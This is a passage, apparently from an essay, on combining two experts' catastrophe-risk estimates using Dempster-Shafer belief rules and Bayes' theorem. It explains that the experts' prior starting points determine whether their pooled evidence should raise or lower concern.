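The same two experts' estimates therefore give a Belief of 32%, 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that putting numbers on Belief is as much an attempt to quantify the unknowable as putting numbers on probability.

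The method also doesn't avoid the need for a prior. Lohn notes that Dempster's rule gives the same 4.2% here as Bayes' theorem, and that ignorance is in effect a prior of 50%. Someone who started at 50% and is now at 15% has found evidence against a catastrophe, so two such experts together should make us less worried than either does alone. But if both started at 1%, each has found evidence for a catastrophe, which multiplied the first expert's odds by about 17 and the second's by about 25. Multiplying the starting odds by both factors gives a probability of 81%. An analyst can tell these cases apart by asking experts where they started as well as where they are now.
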